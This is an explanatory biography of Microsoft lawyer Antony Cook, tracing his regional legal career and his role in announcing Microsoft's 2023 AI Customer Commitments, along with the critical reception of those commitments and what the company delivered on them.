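# Antony Cook: the career of a Microsoft deputy general counsel and his route into AI policy

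## Who is Antony Cook, and how did he come to lead Microsoft's legal team in Asia?

Antony Cook, a lawyer trained in Australia, is a corporate vice president and deputy general counsel of Microsoft, where he leads the lawyers who support commercial sales worldwide. He comes up in discussions of AI policy mainly because he announced Microsoft's AI Customer Commitments, a set of promises to help business customers use AI responsibly, in June 2023. By then he had worked for the company for two decades, mostly in Sydney, Singapore, Istanbul and Dubai.

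The evidence for those years is mostly short biographies. The fullest accompanies Cook's article *Cloud Computing in Asia* (2010), in the *International In-house Counsel Journal*, and is the only source for most of the dates before 2011. Two later biographies, World Justice Project's *Antony Cook* and Delphi Economic Forum's *Antony Cook*, share whole sentences and probably derive from one text by Cook or his employer, so their agreement is weak confirmation. A conference page, European Forum Alpbach's *Anthony Cook*, adds an "h" to his first name in the heading but not in the text. The job and earlier postings match, so this is the same man.

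### In-house lawyers at Microsoft

In-house counsel are lawyers whom a company employs directly. The company is their only client, whereas lawyers at a law firm serve many. Much of their work is contracts. Microsoft's job notice for a senior lawyer covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa lists direct involvement in negotiations with its largest private-sector customers, and the job's purposes include raising revenue and closing deals faster. Before customers of that size sign, Microsoft's lawyers have to satisfy the customers' own lawyers about where their data will be stored, who pays if something goes wrong and whether a regulator will object.

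A company's general counsel is its chief lawyer. A deputy general counsel ranks below and runs one part of the legal department. Microsoft has several deputies. Jennifer Yokoyama has led the lawyers who work with its cloud and AI engineers since July 2021, according to a speaker's biography, ChIPs Network's *Jennifer Yokoyama*. Cindy Randall took over litigation in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle*. Cook spent most of his regional career as an associate general counsel, one rank below deputy.

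All of these lawyers belong to Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA), Microsoft's law and public policy department, formerly called Legal and Corporate Affairs (LCA). Brad Smith, the company's president and vice chairman, oversees it. An older biography of Smith, RightsCon's *Brad Smith*, lists government affairs, public policy, corporate philanthropy and social responsibility among the department's work, along with patents and corporate governance. Many companies separate the people who draft sales contracts from those who talk to ministries, but Microsoft has both in one department, and in its regional offices they have tended to report to the same person.

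Smith himself rose through the regional legal teams. He led the European team for three years, then spent five as the deputy general counsel responsible for the teams outside the United States. He became general counsel in 2002, the year Cook joined Microsoft.

### Hong Kong and an internet start-up

Cook earned a Bachelor of Commerce, with commendation, and a Bachelor of Laws from the University of New South Wales in Sydney. He qualified as a solicitor in New South Wales and was admitted to the state's Supreme Court and to Australia's High Court and Federal Court. The biography printed with Cook's paper does not include years for any of these events.

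He then spent four years as a senior associate, a position below partner, in the Hong Kong office of Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, a large international law firm. He specialised in telecom and IT transactions across Asia.

Cook stayed in the same industry for his next job, as head of business affairs at BT LookSmart, a joint venture in internet search and directories. Only part of the job was legal work, as he was also responsible for business development and operations across Asia and Europe. BT (1999), the British telecommunications company, announced the venture on 10 November 1999 as an equal partnership, worth $200 million, with LookSmart of San Francisco. LookSmart compiled web directories, which are catalogues of websites sorted by subject, and the partners planned to build one for each country they entered. They would run some sites themselves and supply the same service to internet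 providers and other companies, earning money from advertising, licensing and online sales.

Such a plan depends on finding distributors. By March 2000 the venture had expanded to the United Kingdom and signed up the free internet service of Tesco, the supermarket chain, and the broadcaster Channel 4 (BT, 2000). The partners ran the operation from Sydney and planned to open in 19 countries within the year, according to InternetNews' *Looksmart Turns To Sydney For BT Joint Venture*. Cook's biography does not list the agreements he worked on, but business development at such a company would have consisted largely of making deals like these in each country.

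The short-lived venture ended in December 2002, when BT and LookSmart agreed to part. BT was cutting back its internet businesses, and LookSmart owed BT, the venture's lender, money due in March 2003. InternetNews' *BT, LookSmart End Joint Venture* (2002) reported that LookSmart took over what remained in Britain and Japan and paid BT $5 million in cash and a million shares. Cook joined Microsoft in 2002, but it is undocumented whether he left before the venture failed or because it was failing.

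In 2024 European Forum Alpbach credited Cook with more than 30 years in the technology sector, which would mean he started in 1994 or earlier. But he cannot have joined BT LookSmart before November 1999, and if he went there straight from Freshfields, his Hong Kong years began no earlier than late 1995. Either the 30 years are a loose figure or he had an earlier job in the sector that his biographies don't mention. An earlier job is quite possible, since firms do not usually hire new graduates as senior associates.

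### Sydney and Singapore, 2002 to 2010

Cook's first post at Microsoft was in Sydney, where he was responsible for legal support to the company's businesses in Australia and New Zealand. At the beginning of 2006 he moved to Singapore as regional director for public sector support in Asia Pacific. Governments buy a great deal of software, and they are unusual customers because they also write the rules on procurement, privacy and copyright.

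In July 2007 he took over the Legal and Corporate Affairs team for South East Asia, still in Singapore. The author's note on Cook in *Cloud Computing in Asia*, written while he held this post, describes the team's work. The team gave commercial legal support to Microsoft's business groups and to the regional headquarters for manufacturing and operations. It advised the company's offices in each country on their dealings with industry, communities and governments. It also supported campaigns to educate people about intellectual property and to enforce it, which for a software company mainly meant acting against unlicensed copies.

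From 2007 at the latest, Cook ran both sales law and government affairs, and he did so in every later regional post. There is less evidence that he did both before then. His biography mentions only legal support in Sydney, and his public sector job dealt with governments mainly as customers.

### The paper on cloud computing

At the end of his time in South East Asia, Cook co-wrote the article that includes his biography. His co-author was John Galligan, Microsoft's regional director of internet policy for Asia Pacific, whose surname is spelled "Gallighan" on the journal's page. The article came out in December 2010, in the journal's autumn issue, and is listed there under Singapore, cloud computing and IT (Gallighan and Cook, 2010).

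Cloud computing means renting storage and software over the internet from a supplier's data centres instead of running them on one's own machines. In the abstract of *Cloud Computing in Asia*, Cook and Gallighan (2010) describe it as a new era in computing. They claim that it gives individuals more control over their information and lets them move easily between computer, phone and television. They also claim that it creates new economic opportunities by letting people, businesses and governments fit computing to their own needs.

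The abstract makes a case for the product and mentions no law or risk, even though the subtitle refers to "perspectives for in-house counsel", whose job was to look for risks before their companies moved data to somebody else's machines. Other Microsoft lawyers were open with the same readers about the difficulty. Rich Sauer, then a deputy general counsel, described the shift to the cloud in another article for the journal as "a veritable obstacle course of compliance challenges", according to the summary that appears beside Cook and Gallighan's.

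One author ran the lawyers who supported sales in South East Asia, and the other worked on internet policy. They were writing for lawyers at companies that might become customers, much the same audience that Cook would later address about AI.

### Istanbul, Dubai and Singapore again

In January 2011 Cook moved to Istanbul as associate general counsel for the Middle East and Africa. He led 40 people who supported Microsoft's business groups in 27 countries. The biography with his paper lists almost the same duties as for the Singapore job: legal and compliance support for the business, advice on industry, community and government affairs, and support for intellectual property campaigns. Only compliance, which means making sure the company's own staff and dealings stay within the law, is new to the list.

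Cook then moved from Istanbul to Dubai, apparently without changing jobs. World Justice Project and Delphi Economic Forum both list the two cities in that order under a single job title, but neither dates the move. Mike Yeh, who later led the same regional team, also worked from Dubai, according to Microsoft's biography *Mike Yeh*.

The Legal 500's *Microsoft*, an entry in a 2018 guide to company legal teams, describes the sort of work that Cook's Middle East and Africa post covered, in which talks with regulators could also protect sales. When three Gulf states were blocking internet calling services such as Skype, Microsoft's Gulf team went to regulators and internet providers to find out why. The team consisted of its head, a commercial lawyer and a government affairs specialist. Its head, Joanne Fischlin, said that the talks dealt with the states' concerns while limiting the damage to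 Skype for Business, and that they avoided any significant effect on the take-up of Office 365, the company's subscription software. The team also helped colleagues through awkward conversations with customers about compliance. The guide does not mention Cook, who may have left the region by then.

Cook probably returned to Singapore to take over Microsoft's regional legal team between July 2017 and September 2018. Jeff Bullwinkel, who had run the legal and corporate affairs team for Asia Pacific and Japan, left for Amsterdam in July 2017, according to The Legal 500's *Jeff Bullwinkel*. On 24 September 2018, Singapore Management University (2018) identified Cook as Microsoft's associate general counsel and regional director of CELA for Asia Pacific. This dating assumes that Cook directly succeeded Bullwinkel, which is likely, although neither page confirms it.

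The Asia job was bigger than the one he left. Under Bullwinkel, the team had more than 75 people in 11 countries and supported business in over 30. When Yeh held the post after Cook, the team had more than 80 people and covered a territory that ran from India to Australia and New Zealand and up to China, Korea and Japan, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Mike Yeh*. The team gave legal and government affairs support to sales and operations, and Yeh spent much of his time helping customers, including governments, with new legal and policy questions. Like Cook, he had come to Asia from the Middle East and Africa post.

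The announcement that places Cook in Singapore is also an early record of his involvement in AI governance. The university was opening a publicly funded Centre for AI and Data Governance in its law school to support a council advising the Singapore government on the ethical use of AI. Cook joined the centre's expert panel, whose members were to contribute international know-how and connections. The sixteen members were mostly professors and practising lawyers, but they also included an official from the Ministry of Law, another from the Prime Minister's Office, and a second Microsoft executive, Richard Koh.

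Microsoft regarded these seats as part of its relations with government. Two days after the launch, Hon Hsiao-Wuen, who ran the company's research laboratory in Asia, told the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia that AI needed more regulation because clear rules would help the technology mature. The resulting article, *More, not fewer, regulations needed to spur AI developments* (2018), cites the two places on the panel, and a colleague's seat on the advisory council itself, as examples of the company's engagement with governments. Cook's contributions to the panel are not on record. He stayed on it, and is the only member from Microsoft in a later list, SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance's *Expert Panel*. He also sits on the law school's advisory board, which meets at least once a year to advise on courses, funding and links with the profession, according to Singapore Management University's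 *Advisory Board*.

By September 2019 his title had expanded to regional vice president and chief legal counsel for Microsoft Asia. That month he appeared at a meeting that the National Center for APEC organised on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, near Seattle. APEC is the forum for economic cooperation among countries around the Pacific. In 2021 Microsoft promoted him to oversee its regional legal teams worldwide, and Redmond then became his base.

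## What has his job been since 2021?

Cook's promotion was part of CELA's biggest reorganisation in twenty years. Brad Smith announced the reorganisation in a memo to the department on 29 June 2021, at the start of Microsoft's financial year, and also promised the team's largest expansion since 2010. He did not mention Cook in the memo, but he explained why Microsoft wanted its sales lawyers to do more than negotiate contracts.

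### Why Smith reorganised the department

Governments around the world were drafting laws for technology companies. Smith (2021) expected new rules on competition, privacy, cybersecurity, responsible AI, digital safety, telecommunications, trade, consumer protection and accessibility. He wrote that no industry had ever had to adapt so quickly to changes in so many fields of law. He wanted to hire people before the laws passed so that Microsoft could comply with each one on the day it took effect. He told his staff that the company would concentrate on adapting to regulation rather than fighting it, as it had learned to do during two decades of antitrust rules on Windows.

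Customers also wanted more than standard products, according to Smith, and Microsoft's engineers and salespeople now worked together to design systems for particular customers. That made more work for the lawyers, because each system raised its own questions about intellectual property, data and privacy, and had to satisfy the rules of the customer's industry. Hospitals and banks, for example, have different regulators even when they rent the same cloud service.

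Smith then predicted that many of the new rules, including those on privacy, cybersecurity and responsible AI, would bind the industries that used technology as well as the companies that made it. Microsoft would therefore have to help its customers use technology "in a responsible and legally proper way", and much of Cook's later work fits that forecast. Smith wrote this seventeen months before the release of ChatGPT, which put AI on the agenda of most companies' lawyers. He presented helping customers as part of Microsoft's mission, but the company also had an obvious commercial reason to do so, since a customer who doubts that a product is legal to use may not buy it.

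He set the department three priorities up to 2025: to earn public trust and adapt to regulation, to help build the tailored products customers wanted, and to apply technology to problems such as climate change and disinformation. Legal support for sales fell mainly under the second, although Smith expected the lawyers in the field to help with the other two.

### The new structure

Dev Stahlkopf, Microsoft's general counsel, was leaving for the network equipment company Cisco, and Smith divided her job between two people. Hossein Nowbar became general counsel for corporate legal affairs, which covered intellectual property, litigation, compliance and competition. Lisa Tanzi became general counsel for a new team, Customer Experience and Policy. The team combined the lawyers who worked with Microsoft's engineers with those who supported sales and marketing, including CELA's teams in 54 countries.

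Smith put most of the regulatory work elsewhere. Julie Brill, the chief privacy officer, took on the responsible AI team, digital safety and accessibility. Tom Burt kept cybersecurity. The heads of government affairs for the United States, Europe and the United Nations continued to report to Smith.

Cook probably worked under Tanzi, since she took over the teams in 54 countries and his group, according to his biographies, was in more than 50. Tanzi had led the global sales and policy team for the previous three years, so she may already have been his superior when he ran Asia. Both points are inferences because Smith described only the top level of the department, and the appendix with the details is missing from the published copy.

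If Cook did belong to Tanzi's team, he worked in the part of the department that dealt with customers, and he did not run Microsoft's responsible AI team or its lobbying in Washington and Brussels.

### A new post for the regional teams

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Legal Group Reshuffling Creates New In-House Roles* (2021) reported Cook's promotion nine days after the memo. A company source said that Cook, who was still in Singapore, would take a newly created post overseeing all Microsoft's regional legal roles worldwide. The report relied on that one unnamed source, but Cook's later biographies describe a job of much the same scope. Smith had once held a similar post.

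No source gives a date for Cook's promotion to corporate vice president, a senior executive rank at Microsoft. SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping the Future of Law Annual Report 2020* still listed him as an associate general counsel for Asia, and Bloomberg Law called him a regional vice president in July 2021. By 2024, European Forum Alpbach listed him as corporate vice president and deputy general counsel. He may have received both titles with the new post, but that is a guess.

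### Customer and Partner Solutions

Cook leads the Customer and Partner Solutions group (CPS). Partners are companies that resell Microsoft's products, build on them or advise on them. CPS provides all the legal support for Microsoft's commercial sales worldwide and helps Microsoft itself comply with the law. World Justice Project says the group also "pioneers new legal and corporate affairs solutions" to advance business goals and benefit consumers, partners and communities. This description is too vague to show much about daily work, though the AI Customer Commitments of 2023 would fit it.

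The group's name is easy to confuse with that of Microsoft Customer and Partner Solutions (MCAPS), the sales organisation that Cook's lawyers serve. Judson Althoff built MCAPS and runs it. In *Accelerating our commercial growth*, a message to employees, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called MCAPS the company's most important growth engine and made Althoff chief executive of the whole commercial business. Althoff took on marketing and operations as well as sales, which Nadella hoped would bring what Microsoft delivers closer to what customers need. CPS is part of CELA, so its lawyers advise Althoff's salespeople but belong to Smith's department.

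Cook's biographies give different figures for the size of CPS. The Delphi Economic Forum counts more than 380 "legal and government affairs professionals", and the European Forum Alpbach puts CPS at over 380 employees. The World Justice Project counts 200 "legal professionals". All three say the staff are spread across more than 50 countries.

The smaller figure is probably the more recent, because World Justice Project describes Cook as chair of the National Center for APEC and a member of its own board, while the other two biographies give him junior positions at both organisations. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the later biography leaves out the government affairs staff, who would then number about 180. Alternatively, CPS may have lost those people to another part of CELA. Layoffs explain little of the difference, at least at headquarters. Bloomberg Government found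 at least 30 lawyers' jobs among Microsoft's 2025 job cuts in Washington State.

The group had 380 people, more than nine times as many as the team Cook had led from Istanbul, but it averaged fewer than eight people per country. The Asia team alone would have made up about a fifth of the total, so the teams in many smaller markets must have been tiny.

### Outside posts

Cook also chairs the National Center for APEC (NCAPEC), an American organisation that connects companies with the Asia-Pacific forum. NCAPEC is the secretariat for the American members of APEC's Business Advisory Council, and it has an affiliate that helps host countries put on the annual APEC summit for chief executives. Microsoft was one of its founding members in 1994. Cook served on the executive committee of NCAPEC's board before he became chair. For its thirtieth anniversary, NCAPEC interviewed him as chair about APEC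 and new technology.

Cook joined the leadership council of the World Justice Project, which campaigns for the rule of law, and later its board. William Neukom, Microsoft's first general counsel and Smith's predecessor, founded the organization in 2006 and served as its chief executive. According to the World Justice Project, it is best known for its Rule of Law Index, which compares legal systems around the world.

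He joined the advisory board of Singapore Management University's law school by 2020, while he was working in Asia, and stayed on it after his promotion. The other members include judges of Singapore's Supreme Court, partners at international law firms, and senior lawyers or compliance chiefs from the bank DBS and the sovereign wealth fund GIC.

The three organisations keep Cook in touch with trade officials, judges and other companies' lawyers. Many of these people have to decide what to do about AI, although it is not the main concern of any of the organisations.

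### New superiors, and whether he is still in the post

The leadership above Cook has changed several times since 2021. Tanzi retired after almost three decades at the company. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Names Nowbar as Legal Chief, Palmer as General Counsel* (2023) reported that in September 2023 Smith promoted Nowbar to chief legal officer and Jonathan Palmer, the head of litigation, to general counsel. Who took charge of the sales lawyers at that point is undocumented.

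In March 2025 Microsoft promoted CJ Mahoney, a deputy US trade representative in Donald Trump's first administration, to general counsel. Mahoney described his new job as leading the lawyers who support engineering, sales and marketing, according to Roach (2025) in *Cross-party politics*. That description covers CPS, so he was probably Cook's superior. Lisa Monaco, a deputy attorney general under Joe Biden, joined the company the same year, as president of global affairs, with responsibility for cybersecurity policy and initiatives with governments. If CPS did lose its government affairs staff, they may plausibly have moved to her organisation, though no source mentions such a transfer.

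Nowbar left in September 2025, and Palmer succeeded him as chief legal officer. Global Legal Post's *Microsoft promotes GC to CLO role as legal chief steps down* lists litigation, antitrust, employment, mergers, intellectual property and compliance among Palmer's duties. It doesn't list support for sales, which is another reason to think Cook reported to Mahoney. Brill was retiring too, and Cari Benn took over as chief privacy officer. At least three of the four people Smith had put in charge of the main legal and regulatory teams in 2021 had now left or were leaving.

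Mahoney left his new job within a year to become Meta's chief legal officer in January 2026. Gorman (2026) reported in *Microsoft Legal Shifts After GC Leaves To Join Meta* that a longtime Microsoft lawyer and executive was taking over his group as part of an "integration". This was probably Teresa Hutson, whom Smith had chosen in 2021 to run the department's work on technology and corporate responsibility. Her biography from NAWL, an association of women lawyers, describes her as general counsel for the Technology and Services Group, in charge of legal support for engineering, sales, marketing, regulation and compliance. These are Mahoney's duties plus regulation and compliance, which is consistent with a merger of teams.

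If Hutson is now Cook's superior, one person again oversees both the sales lawyers and much of the regulatory work that Smith separated from them in 2021.

There is no sign that Cook left during these changes, but the evidence that he stayed is indirect. SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping the Future of Law Yearbook 2024-2025*, from about October 2025, lists him as corporate vice president and deputy general counsel of Microsoft. So does an undated list of advisory board members that Singapore Management University still had online in November 2026. That list was evidently revised after the yearbook, since it includes a new member and gives Justice Hoo Sheau Peng her later title as a judge of the Court of Appeal. But it still gives the old title of the board's chairman, who joined the same court in October 2025, so Cook's title could also be out of date.

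A Delphi Economic Forum page filed under "speakers-2026" reuses the biography that gives him a staff of 380. The session that goes with that biography took place on a Thursday the 11th, which fits the forum of April 2024, so the page is not better evidence of his current role. Cook probably still has the job in December 2026, but no dated source from this year confirms it.

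## How did that job bring him into AI policy?

Cook came to AI policy through Microsoft's customers. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies wanted to use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Their lawyers needed to know what the law required and who would pay if somebody sued. Cook led the lawyers who supported Microsoft's sales to those companies. In June 2023 he announced the AI Customer Commitments, three promises to help customers with such problems. The commitments included pressing governments for workable AI rules.

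Only parts of that account are documented. Smith and Nowbar (2023) wrote in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* that customers were asking whether they could use Copilot, Microsoft's brand of AI assistants, without worrying about copyright claims. Technology Record, a trade magazine that interviewed Cook in autumn 2023, introduced him as the leader of the AI Assurance Program, the second of the three commitments. No source states that customers' questions reached Microsoft through Cook's group or that the group drafted the commitments, though both are likely given the group's job. Other people at Microsoft may instead have written the commitments, and the company may have chosen Cook to announce them because he dealt with customers.

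Microsoft said such doubts were slowing the adoption of AI. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which more than 30% of respondents named a lack of governance and risk management tools as the top barrier to adopting AI. The survey carries Microsoft's name, so it is not neutral evidence. Cook had made a similar point to Technology Record, saying that customers wanted to get responsible AI in place quickly to stay competitive.

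### The three commitments

Microsoft (2023) published Cook's announcement on its blog on 8 June. Cook argued that technology companies and governments could not supply all the safeguards, and that every organisation that built or used AI would need its own governance system. Such a system sets rules about who approves a use of AI, who checks it and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Smith had forecast in 2021 that AI rules would bind Microsoft's customers as well as Microsoft, and Cook was now offering those customers help.

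The first commitment was to share what Microsoft had learned. Cook promised customers the company's Responsible AI Standard, which is its internal rulebook for building AI systems, and the forms its staff use to assess a system's likely impact. He also promised parts of the staff training course, experts around the world to answer questions, and Transparency Notes, which describe in everyday language what an AI service can and cannot do.

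Much of this was already available. Microsoft had released the Standard in 2022 and published Transparency Notes since 2019, according to its 2025 report. Cook also cited the "nearly 350" engineers, lawyers and policy experts who worked on responsible AI at the company. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper for the United Kingdom that apparently dates from early 2024, gives the same figure and adds that only 129 of them worked on it full-time.

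The second commitment was to create the AI Assurance Program. The third was to support customers as they deployed their own AI systems, and Cook promised a dedicated team of AI legal and regulatory experts in regions around the world to do this. He did not say how large the team would be, whether it was separate from the experts in the first commitment, or whether Microsoft would hire new people for it. His own group already had lawyers around the world, so it was the obvious place for the team.

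Under the third commitment, Microsoft would also work with selected partners to advise the customers they shared. Some partners already ran consulting practices that helped companies test and adopt AI. The first two selected were PwC and EY, large accounting and consulting firms. Cook did not say whether customers would have to pay for the advice.

### The AI Assurance Program

The program was meant to help customers make sure that the AI applications they ran on Microsoft's platforms met "the legal and regulatory requirements for responsible AI". When Cook promised this help in June 2023, few such requirements existed. He wrote that governments were still working out how existing laws applied to AI and what new ones they might need, and the first obligations under the European Union's AI Act took effect only in February 2025.

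The program had four parts. One was to help customers deal with their regulators, as Microsoft had done for banks that moved to the cloud. Another was to attest to how Microsoft was implementing the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US standards agency, NIST, had published that January. The framework has four functions: setting policies and responsibilities ("govern"), identifying the risks of a particular system ("map"), testing how serious they are ("measure") and reducing them ("manage"). A hospital that bought an AI service from Microsoft could show the attestation to its regulator as evidence that the company worked carefully. But an attestation is weaker evidence than an outside audit, because the company is describing its own conduct.

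The third part was customer councils, where Microsoft would bring customers together and ask how it could provide the most useful and legally compliant AI tools.

The last part was regulatory advocacy. This was an odd thing to offer customers, since Microsoft was already lobbying on AI and had published its five-point plan for regulation the month before. But a company that operates in twenty countries has an interest in what Cook called "interoperable" regulation, meaning national rules that fit together. With this promise, the programme took on influencing AI law as well as giving customers legal help.

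### The precedent in banking

Cook's model for the program was Microsoft's work with the financial industry. He wrote that the company had worked closely with banks and their regulators for several years so that the industry could move to the cloud and still meet its legal obligations. He gave no names, dates or results.

Microsoft's *Cloud is critical to digital transformation in the Asia Pacific financial sector* (2016), a press release from Hong Kong, gives an idea of what that work involved. It summarises a study that Microsoft commissioned from Forrester Consulting, which interviewed 34 senior IT decision-makers at financial firms in nine countries. Some firms believed in regulatory restrictions on cloud use that did not exist. Firms that understood the rules better were more likely to adopt public cloud services, which run on a supplier's shared machines. Banks also expected cloud companies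 to talk to regulators themselves, so that projects would comply and win approval.

The study shows why Microsoft would want its lawyers to explain banking rules to banks, since some customers were holding back because of prohibitions that did not exist. But it covered only 34 people and was paid for by a cloud seller, so it cannot show how well the approach worked. Neal Suggs, another senior Microsoft lawyer, spoke for the company in the press release. Cook does not appear in it, and was probably still working in the Middle East and Africa at the time. He would have inherited this work when he took over the Asia team a year or two later.

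The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because most industries had no AI regulator in 2023. Banks already had established regulators and detailed published rules when they moved to the cloud, so Microsoft's lawyers could check a contract against those rules.

### Know your cloud, customers and content

Cook took a second idea from banking. Banks have to follow "know your customer" rules, which are meant to catch money laundering and other crime. When a florist opens an account, the bank verifies her identity, estimates what payments she is likely to make, and watches for transactions that don't fit. If large transfers arrive from abroad, the bank has to look into them.

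Microsoft proposed extending the principle to AI as KY3C, a duty to know one's cloud, customers and content. Cook wrote that Microsoft wanted to work with its customers to apply KY3C as part of the Assurance Program. Neither he nor the UK paper explained what a customer would have to do.

Suppose a company uses Microsoft's AI models to run a service that turns written scripts into short videos. Knowing its cloud would mean finding out which data centre and model produced the videos and how well the operator secured them. Knowing its customers would mean checking who was opening each account and judging the risk. An anonymous buyer who orders hundreds of clips of a politician in the week before an election is a greater risk than a furniture shop that wants advertisements. The company would then monitor the accounts for unusual use, as a bank does. Knowing its content would mean labelling the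 videos as AI-generated, perhaps by attaching a digital record of their origin. In the UK paper, Microsoft supported compulsory labels for AI-generated audio and video so that the public would know what it was seeing.

The imaginary company would have to pay for all this and might lose sales to competitors that asked fewer questions. Banks accept similar costs because the law requires them to, but KY3C was not legally binding in 2023. Microsoft was offering to help customers apply it voluntarily while also proposing that governments make it a legal duty.

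Cook presented the "know your customer" rules as something Microsoft had learned from its cloud work with banks, but the two are only loosely related. That work was about whether banks could safely rely on a supplier, whereas the rules govern how banks treat their own clients.

### His chapter for British customers

Cook has his own chapter, "Helping our UK customers develop and deploy AI responsibly", in the UK paper. Much of it repeats the June post. The biographical note puts his group at more than 350 legal and government affairs staff, close to the higher figure in his other biographies.

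The main addition is an account of how Microsoft limits harm from its own AI products. Experts from several fields review a system, after which engineers may change its training data, filter harmful output or block queries on sensitive topics. Microsoft may then release the product to a few customers with well-defined uses and check that the safeguards work before offering it more widely. Cook also lists software that customers can use themselves, including Azure Content Safety, which detects hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm material in text and images. Cook was explaining engineers' methods to buyers, and nothing suggests that his lawyers developed them.

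The chapter adds little about the commitments themselves. Cook wrote that the Assurance Program was open to customers around the world and that Microsoft would look for European partners to join PwC and EY. He listed three parts of the program instead of four, leaving out the promise to attest to the NIST framework, though Microsoft still commits to implementing the framework elsewhere in the paper. The program appears in another chapter as the "AI Assessment Program", which suggests that the name was not yet well established even inside the company.

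### The Customer Copyright Commitment

On 7 September 2023, three months after Cook's post, Brad Smith and Hossein Nowbar announced the promise with the most obvious financial value, the Copilot Copyright Commitment (now the Customer Copyright Commitment). Authors and artists were objecting to the use of their work in AI systems, and customers feared that a Copilot might give them text or pictures that infringed copyright.

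Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers if a third party sued them for copyright infringement over their use of Copilot or its output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. Smith and Nowbar reasoned that because Microsoft was charging for the product, legal trouble from its use should be Microsoft's problem. They pointed out that the company had defended customers against patent claims for roughly two decades.

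The promise applies only if the customer leaves on the product's content filters and other safety systems, does not try to produce infringing material, and does not feed in material it has no right to use. An advertising agency that kept the filters on would be covered if it asked Copilot for a brochure and got a paragraph from somebody's book, but not if it pasted in a novel without permission and asked for a sequel.

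The promise took effect on 1 October 2023, according to a licensing notice (Microsoft, 2023). It first covered paid commercial Copilots and Bing Chat Enterprise, a chatbot for businesses. On 15 November Microsoft gave it its current name and extended it to the Azure OpenAI Service, which customers use to build their own applications on OpenAI's models. Customers of that service must also put in place the safeguards Microsoft requires.

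Thurrott's *Microsoft to Indemnify Corporation Customers That Use Copilot AI* called the promise a major advance over the June commitments. That seems right, since a company can hold Microsoft to an indemnity in its contract but would struggle to enforce an offer to share lessons. Foley (2023) was more sceptical in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*, and noted that commercial customers could so far get only some of the Copilots.

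Cook's part in the copyright promise is undocumented. He described the promise to Technology Record alongside the three commitments, and his lawyers presumably had to explain it to customers during contract talks.

### Criticism

The June announcement did not much impress the trade press. In Redmondmag's *Microsoft Floats AI Customer Commitments*, which spells Cook's first name "Anthony", the reporter wrote that the commitments appeared to be "general statements of principle" and that Microsoft had not described the Assurance Program in detail. The criticism was fair, because Cook had given no starting date, budget or measure by which a customer could tell whether Microsoft had kept its word. The lack of settled law excuses some of the vagueness about regulation, but Microsoft could have said how many experts it would provide or when the councils would meet.

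TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want us to be scared of AI* called the company's efforts "too little too late" because Microsoft had released its AI products before discussing how to look after users. The reviewer still expected the new resources to help business owners. She judged the commitments partly by how well they protected people using Bing's chatbot, although Cook had addressed them to organisations.

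Both articles also mentioned that Microsoft had recently cut an AI ethics team, a story that Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* broke in March 2023. The company had dismissed the whole ethics and society team in its AI organisation as part of 10,000 job cuts. Current and former employees told Platformer that this left nobody dedicated to tying Microsoft's AI principles closely to the design of its products. Fortune's *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Microsoft, in reply, praised the team's "trailblazing work". Microsoft also said it was still investing in responsible AI, according to Neowin's *Microsoft lays off its team responsible for ensuring responsible AI*.

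The layoffs did not prevent Microsoft from keeping its promises to customers, and the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal AI rules, survived. But Cook's first commitment offered Microsoft's own practice as an example, so customers had reason to ask whether that practice had become worse. No answer from Cook to this criticism is on record. The closest he came was to concede, in a line CIO Dive quoted from his original post, that the commitments were "only the start".

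### What Microsoft delivered

Microsoft has published a report on its responsible AI work each year since 2024. The 2025 report has a separate page on the AI Customer Commitments, where Microsoft wrongly writes that it launched them in 2023 "starting with our Customer Copyright Commitment". Cook had announced them three months before that promise existed. The copyright promise had apparently become the one that mattered most to the company. In 2024 Microsoft extended it to resellers, so customers who buy a qualifying Copilot through one get the same protection.

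The customer pages of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on 1 September 2026, do not mention the commitments, though some of the same work continues. The table compares the June 2023 commitments with what the two reports disclose about customers and governance.

| Promise | Evidence in the 2025 and 2026 reports |
|---|---|
| Publish internal documents | 40 Transparency Notes by 2025, counting those from before the promise; 20 newer "cards" describing applications and platforms since January 2026 |
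| Share training | An AI literacy guide for customers and vendors; training and knowledge-sharing that reached more than 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in a year |
| Help with regulators | Guidance on the EU AI Act, but no example of Microsoft helping a customer with a regulator |
| Attest to use of the NIST framework | Both reports describe Microsoft's work under the framework's four functions |
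| Customer councils | None |
| KY3C | None |
| Regulatory advocacy | Microsoft joined the process of drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2024 |
| Regional team of AI legal experts | Hundreds of meetings and events with customers, but no mention of the team |
| Partner programme with PwC and EY | None |

Microsoft has gone beyond the NIST promise in one respect, by certifying nine AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Certification involves an audit, which should give customers more assurance than Microsoft's own account of how it follows voluntary guidance.

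The Assurance Program is harder to trace. Microsoft has not published evidence that the program, which Cook led, ever operated as a distinct service. The company's 2025 page about the commitments does not name it. In the corresponding pages for 2026, "assurance" refers to schemes run by other bodies, such as the engineering consortium MLCommons, and the only council in the section on outside feedback is made up of teenagers. A company has no duty to list every program in an annual report, so the customer councils may have met in private, and PwC and EY may still be advising Microsoft's customers.

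## What has he said about how AI should be governed?

Cook wants governments to regulate AI. He thinks the rules should focus on the most dangerous uses, let companies work out how to comply, and be compatible across borders. He explained this most fully to the Egyptian magazine Business Monthly, in *AI's Impact On Daily Life With Antony Cook, Microsoft VP* (2024). Nearly all of it was already Microsoft's position, and parts repeat almost word for word what Brad Smith had written the year before.

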